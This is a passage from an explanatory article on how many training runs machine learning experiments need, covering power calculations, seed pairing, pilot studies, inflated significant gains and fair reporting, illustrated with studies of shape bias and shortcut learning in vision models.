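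The largest reported gain is in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). To imitate the development of human sight, they started training with blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless pictures and gradually improved the quality. On a set of 1.5 million photographs, the strongest version of this method raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version raised it to 70% and also increased ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%.

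Most of these figures come from one run per setting, and the plotted spread is across 16 object categories, not across seeds. This seriously weakens the evidence for the two-point gain in accuracy. It matters much less for the 56-point gain in shape bias, especially since shape bias also rose on two other training sets and in eight other architectures. In a separate experiment on a smaller training set, showing the same degraded pictures in random order produced less shape bias, so the order seems to matter as well as the degradation.

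Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. Networks with ordinary training scored 8.7%, those trained on stylised pictures scored 14.3%, and those trained with the strongest version of the study's own method scored 36.2%. Stylised training looks much better on tests with conflicting cues than on this other test of shape, which is a reason to use more kinds of test as well as more runs.

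Newer training recipes have also changed the baseline. In the shuffling test described earlier, Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with a modern recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, up from 28%. They caution that some modern augmentations, such as Cutout, resemble the shuffling, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with damaged pictures. Relying less on texture also isn't always desirable. In their tests on aerial and satellite images, removing texture greatly reduced accuracy, probably because texture is a core feature of classes such as fields and residential areas.

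## How many runs does a small effect need, and how should they be spent?

A comparison needs more runs when the gain is small relative to the variation between runs. In the texture-bias study, ten runs per method were enough to establish a gain of 0.6 points on ImageNet, where the standard deviation across identical runs was at most 0.2 points. They were not enough to establish a larger gain of 1.4 points on silhouettes, where the standard deviation was about 2.6 points.

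### The power calculation

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose each of two groups has $n$ runs, the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, and the true gain is $\delta$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that threshold, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

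$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2},\qquad d=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 4 points, which is plausible for worst-group accuracy. The values in the last column are slightly higher than the formula gives because a t-test also estimates the standard deviation from the same runs.

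| True gain | $d$ | Formula | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 4 points | 1 | 15.7 | 17 |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 62.8 | 64 |
| 1 point | 0.25 | 251 | about 250 |

If the scores are normally distributed, a Mann-Whitney test needs about 5% more runs than a t-test, or one more run per group to detect a gain of 4 points and about 12 more to detect a gain of 1 point. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, notes that rank tests compare better with t-tests when extreme results are common, so the extra runs are worthwhile as protection against the occasional failed run.

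With five runs per group, a t-test has about a 29% chance of detecting a 4-point gain and an 11% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, so most such experiments will find nothing significant even if the augmentation works. If the true gain on the silhouettes is 1.4 points, detecting it reliably would take about 55 runs per method.

Detecting a small effect on a yes-or-no outcome can take even more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn tasks in a grid world, compares networks with and without memory, using the same seeds for both. One of its measures is the share of runs that learn the task at all. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in that share would take 93 seeds, and a difference of 5 points would take 369. Showing that augmentation makes failed runs rarer poses much the same problem.

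### A five-run test that failed and a fifteen-run test that succeeded

The formula assumes normally distributed scores. Nugent and Deng instead estimated power from real training runs. Their November 2026 paper is about reducing a vision model's largest errors, not about shortcuts. Its method searches for difficult synthetic scenes during training, and one of the tasks is to estimate which way a surface faces at each pixel.

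On that task, the worst error averaged 27 degrees over five runs of the new method, against 37 to 43 degrees for the three strongest baselines. None of the three differences was significant (p = 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15). Four of the five runs had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth reached 44. That single run prevented significance, because a test with five runs per method requires one method to have the lower error in nearly every pairing of their runs.

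To estimate how likely such a failure was, Nugent and Deng divided each method's five results by their geometric mean, leaving only the relative spread between runs. They then drew results at random from these values, multiplied the baseline's by 1.5 to create a known difference, and applied the Mann-Whitney test. They repeated this 4,000 times for each number of runs.

| Runs per method | Chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference |
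|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 15 | 84% |

The researchers also repeated the experiment with fifteen seeds. The new method's average worst error was again 27 degrees, and its advantage over the strongest baseline fell slightly, from 1.40-fold to 1.35-fold. This time, every comparison had a p-value of 0.002 or less. Since the estimated effect had barely changed, the first test had failed because it had too few runs.

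The simulated percentages are rough because they depend on only five real runs per method. One of the new method's five runs had a worst error above 40 degrees, so the probability of such a run in the simulation is one in five. In the replication, two of fifteen runs had an error that large.

### Planning from a pilot

The power formula needs a standard deviation, which researchers often estimate from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues did this with two versions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Five seeds of each gave a large difference but a p-value of 0.1. Using the pilot's averages and standard deviations, they calculated that a one-sided test had a 51% chance of missing a difference of that size with five seeds and a 19% chance with ten. They then ran ten seeds of each and got a p-value of 0.0037.

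A pilot can also suggest the wrong number of runs, because a standard deviation from five runs is very imprecise. If the scores are normal, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from a third to eight times the number calculated. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a pilot that underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would lead researchers to plan 7 runs per group when they needed 17.

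Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives. Twenty runs narrow the range for the standard deviation to 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. If a comparison needs only 17 runs per group, such a pilot takes more runs than the experiment. Published results from many runs of a similar baseline may then be a better starting point.

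The gain in the formula should be the smallest one worth detecting, not the gain observed in the pilot. Researchers are most likely to follow up a pilot that went well, and the gain observed in such a pilot is likely to be larger than the true gain.

### Why significant gains are too large

Suppose an augmentation truly adds 2 points, the standard deviation across runs is 4 points, and a researcher trains five networks with the augmentation and five without. The standard error of the estimated gain is then about 2.5 points. To be significant in a t-test with eight degrees of freedom, the estimated gain must exceed 2.31 standard errors, or about 5.8 points, so even an accurate estimate of 2 points would not be significant.

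The significance threshold is higher when the runs happen to be more spread out. Allowing for this, the significant gains would average about 6 points, three times the true value. A few in every hundred significant results would show a loss instead of a gain. If researchers publish only the significant results, the augmentation will appear to add about 6 points in the literature, even though each test was done correctly.

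More runs reduce the exaggeration. With 64 runs per group, the threshold for significance is about 1.4 points, and significant estimates of the same 2-point gain average about 2.2 points. Large effects are exaggerated little even in small studies. A true gain of 10 points would be significant in about 93% of experiments with five runs per group, so leaving out the nonsignificant results hardly changes the average estimate.

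In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Dallas Card and colleagues present evidence that underpowered experiments are common in language-processing research. They conclude that a statistically significant improvement from a small sample is likely to exaggerate the true effect or get its direction wrong. They recommend simple power analyses and larger test sets.

A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives, but it makes the gains that pass even more exaggerated. With five runs per group, a threshold of 0.01 requires an estimated gain of about 8.5 points instead of 5.8. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, lists a stricter threshold among the proposed remedies for flexible evaluation choices.

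Readers can check a reported gain by comparing it with the smallest gain that could have been significant in the same study. A gain just above that threshold is probably an overestimate. If the gain is several times the threshold, selection for significance is much less likely to explain its size.

### Fewer variants

Few researchers can train 64 networks of each kind, so it matters how they divide the runs they have. Testing fewer variants often helps most. Each row of the next table uses 60 runs, divided equally among a baseline and the variants. The third column shows the smallest true gain that a t-test would detect with 80% power without correction for multiple comparisons, again assuming a standard deviation of 4 points. The last column divides the significance threshold by the number of variants, as the Holm correction does for the smallest p-value.

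| Variants | Runs of each | Smallest detectable gain | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 8.1 points | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 5.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 3 | 15 | 4.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 30 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |

If there are good reasons to try eleven variants, a researcher can first screen them with two runs each. That uses 22 runs and leaves 19 new runs each for the variant that scored best and the baseline, enough to detect a gain of about 3.7 points. With only two screening runs per variant, the researcher may well pick the wrong one, but the final test is still fair because it uses only new runs.

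When several variants share one baseline, the baseline should get more runs than any variant, because errors in its average affect every comparison. The most efficient ratio of baseline runs to runs per variant is the square root of the number of variants. With four variants, the baseline should get twice as many runs as each variant.

### More test examples

A larger test set can reduce the number of runs needed, because part of the variation between runs comes from the particular pictures in the test set. How much it helps depends on how much the networks themselves differ.

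In the earlier example, a minority group has 180 test pictures and an average accuracy of 85%. If the networks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of their measured accuracies is 2.1 points. Quadrupling the test set to 720 pictures reduces this to 1.4 points and cuts the number of runs needed by 58%. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same increase reduces the measured standard deviation only from 3.5 to 3.1 points and cuts the number of runs by 21%.

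Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks resembled the first case, since most of their variation came from the choice of test pictures. Worst-group accuracy on a strong shortcut is more likely to resemble the second. Even then, extra test pictures are often a good use of money. Labelling several hundred pictures of waterbirds on land may cost less than training dozens of networks, and it reduces an error that all the networks share and more runs cannot remove.

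That shared error can be the main limit on a study. *Memory or a Clock?* estimates that measuring the gap between its two types of network to within 5 points would take 21 seeds if the conclusion covers only the 64 maps in its test, but 178 if it covers maps in general. No number of seeds would be enough to measure the success rate of the network without memory that precisely, because the uncertainty from having only 64 maps is already larger than 5 points.

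### When pairing runs helps

Another way to save runs is to pair them, giving both methods the same seed or the same split of the data and analysing the difference within each pair. If $r$ is the correlation between paired scores and both methods have the same standard deviation, the variance of the difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-r),$$

so the number of pairs needed is about $15.7(1-r)/d^2$. For a gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 4, a correlation of 0.5 would halve the requirement from about 64 pairs to 32. A correlation of 0.1 would save only six or so. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds that a negative correlation makes pairing less efficient than independent runs.

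Pairing by data split usually makes sense, because an unusually hard split tends to lower both scores. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues recommend drawing a new random split for each pair of runs and training both methods on it. They also recommend sharing seeds where possible, but two different architectures can't share starting weights.

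Sharing a seed is less useful for testing augmentation. Krishnamachari warns that if two methods draw from the same stream of random numbers at different rates, they soon stop getting the same values. Augmentation draws extra numbers to alter each picture, so the order of the examples may no longer match after the first few steps. Using separate random streams for the starting weights, the order and the alterations prevents this. But even when the order and all the other weights matched, a tiny change to one weight made Jordan's networks diverge almost completely.

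The correlation also tends to fall as the two methods differ more. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) uses the same seeds to simulate births and maternal deaths with and without a medical intervention. The paired results were more strongly correlated when the intervention reached 10% of patients than when it reached 90%. An augmentation strong enough to break a shortcut may therefore leave too little correlation for pairing to help much.

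### Ten pairs of runs on UrbanCars

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) used ten shared seeds to test a method for reducing shortcut learning. The method starts with features from a frozen pretrained network. It takes pairs of pictures that differ only in something the classifier should ignore, such as the same car on two backgrounds, and finds the directions in which their features differ most. It then removes those directions from the features and fits a simple classifier.

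UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Bai and colleagues gave GRIT 256 pairs, some differing only in the object and the rest only in the background. They compared GRIT with ordinary training and with prediction consistency, which uses the same pairs to penalise a classifier when its output differs within a pair. For each seed, they averaged the results over three sets of pairs, then took the difference between the two methods being compared.

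The table shows the average difference in worst-group accuracy over the ten seeds. The last column is an estimate of the correlation between paired runs, calculated from the width of each interval and the methods' standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT and prediction consistency, 256 object pairs | 1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | about 0.1 |
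| GRIT with 202 object pairs and ordinary training | 47.2 (42.6 to 51.9) | about 0.2 |
| GRIT with 202 object pairs and GRIT with 142 | −3.8 (−4.8 to −2.9) | about 0.6 |

The gain of 47.2 points is beyond doubt, even though its interval is the widest of the three. The gain of 1.3 points could be real or due to the choice of seeds, and Bai and colleagues say it does not establish a difference. If the true gain is 1.3 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 30 shared seeds. Each run here only fits a linear classifier to stored features, so 30 would have been feasible.

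Pairing by seed helped little in the first two comparisons, which involve different methods. It helped more in the third, where the two versions of GRIT differ only in their mix of pairs. These correlations are rough because each comparison has only ten pairs of runs, so an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

The intervals also cover only variation between training runs on fixed data. Each UrbanCars group has 125 test pictures, so the accuracy of about 44% in the first comparison has a standard error of 4.4 points from the choice of pictures alone. Both methods share part of that error, but a gain of 1.3 points might still not appear on new pictures.

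### Why three pairs are too few

Pairing helps less in small studies because there are fewer differences to analyse. With five pairs, a paired t-test has four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for an unpaired test, so its confidence interval is wider unless the correlation within pairs is above about 0.3. The loss is greater for permutation tests, as described earlier.

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a protocol for researchers who can afford only a few seeds:

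1. Train the baseline and the new method with each seed, and record the difference in accuracy.
2. Draw repeatedly from these differences, with replacement, to construct a bootstrap confidence interval for the average. The protocol uses a version that corrects for bias and skew.
3. Flip the signs of the differences at random many times, and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. This gives a p-value.
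4. Claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and p is below 0.05.

Du tested the protocol with three seeds on image and text classification, using changes such as stronger augmentation and softened labels. No improvement was significant under the protocol. In the clearest case, on news headlines, the average gain was 1.03 points, with a bootstrap interval from 0.76 to 1.20. Welch's test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24.

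Du presents this as desirable caution, but three seeds allow only eight patterns of signs, so the exact p-value can never be below 2/8, or 0.25. (The reported 0.24 comes from sampling the patterns at random.) The protocol would reject a 50-point gain as well as a one-point gain. Du suggests that the protocol can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but five seeds can't reach 0.05 either, so at least six are needed.

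The bootstrap interval has the opposite fault. It can't extend beyond the largest and smallest of the three differences, so it lies above zero whenever all three are positive. If a method has no effect and positive and negative differences are equally likely, this happens one time in eight. Du's experiments couldn't show this because the scenarios without an improvement compared a method with itself on the same seeds, so every difference was exactly zero.

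*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) reports three paired seeds more informatively. It gives the average difference with a t-interval, which for three pairs extends 4.3 standard errors on each side, and states that its sign test can't give a p-value below 0.25. The interval assumes that the differences are normally distributed, but its width shows how little three runs can establish, and a very large effect would still stand out.

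### Reporting every run

Many papers report no significance test. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) cites a survey by Dror and colleagues of 180 experimental papers on language processing. Only 63 checked statistical significance, and only 36 used a correct test. For small studies, the most useful remedy is to publish the score of every run. Readers can then see whether one failed run distorts the average, and apply whichever test they prefer.

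*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) tests extra training images with four matched seeds and reports all four results for each setting, so readers can distinguish a consistent gain from one produced by a single run. It also states that its bootstrap intervals describe only agreement among those runs, not the uncertainty from having 31 test photographs.

Researchers should decide before training what would justify excluding a run. Krishnamachari's rule is to exclude runs for a stated fault, such as a hardware crash, and never for a disappointing score. Researchers should also report how many runs they excluded. If a training method often fails, its failure rate is part of the result.

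A paper should report its main result as the gain in points, followed by the confidence interval and then the p-value. For the earlier five-run example, that would be "a gain of 4.2 points (95% interval: −2.0 to 10.4; p = 0.22)". Readers who care about a gain of several points can also see from the wide interval that more runs would be worthwhile.

### Choosing the measure and tuning fairly

Researchers should also choose one primary measure before seeing the results. Someone who tests average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and flip rate on three datasets has nine chances to find a significant gain. Other measures are useful, especially the loss of accuracy on ordinary data, but researchers should report them whether or not they favour the method.

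The rule for choosing settings needs the same care, because changing it can reverse the result. When Bai and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy, GRIT with 202 object pairs reached 67.9% accuracy in the worst group, against 56.7% with background pairs only. When they instead weighted the validation groups by their frequency in training, the version with object pairs was 6.5 points worse (95% interval: 4.8 to 8.3). More seeds would have made both estimates more precise but would not have resolved the contradiction.

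Every method should get the same tuning effort. Bai and colleagues tried each setting with three seeds, ran the best three settings with two more, and trained the chosen one with ten new seeds to avoid counting lucky runs. They also retrained the baseline with GRIT's learning rate and weight penalty. Its worst-group accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.4% with its own settings, so the learning rate and weight penalty do not explain GRIT's gain.

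### Stopping when the result looks good

A researcher who adds runs until p falls below 0.05 will get too many false positives, because each new test is another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose someone tests a useless augmentation after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per group and stops at the first significant result. If the standard deviation is known, the overall risk of a false positive is about 14%, not 5%. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%.

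The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. Another is to plan the interim tests and use a stricter threshold. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 0.016 for each keeps the overall false-positive risk near 5%. Nugent and Deng risked the same problem by running their larger study because the first result had not been significant. But they reported both studies, and the later p-values were low enough to remain significant after correcting for two tests.

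Abuah points out that standard corrections such as Bonferroni assume a complete list of tests, so they don't cover tests added after seeing the results. TACET, the programming language Abuah describes, gives an analysis a fixed budget for errors. Each claim uses part of the budget, and a supported claim restores some of it. This controls roughly what proportion of the supported claims are false, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the risk of any false claim to 5%.

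### Claiming that there is no effect

To claim that an augmentation has no effect or leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. A non-significant result alone doesn't support either claim. Krishnamachari recommends setting the margin before the experiment and claiming equivalence only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies inside it.

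With a margin of 2 points, for example, an interval from −1.1 to 1.4 would support a claim of no important difference. GRIT's interval of −0.5 to 3.0 would not, because its advantage over prediction consistency could be as large as 3 points. For a claim that augmentation does no harm, only the lower end matters. If the margin is 1 point and the interval for the change in ordinary accuracy runs from −0.5 to 3.0, the data are good evidence that any loss is smaller than 1 point.

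Showing equivalence takes more runs than detecting a difference as large as the margin, because both ends of the interval have to fall within the margin. With a standard deviation of 4 points and a margin of 2, an augmentation that truly has no effect would need about 85 runs per group for an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 1 point, it would need about 340.
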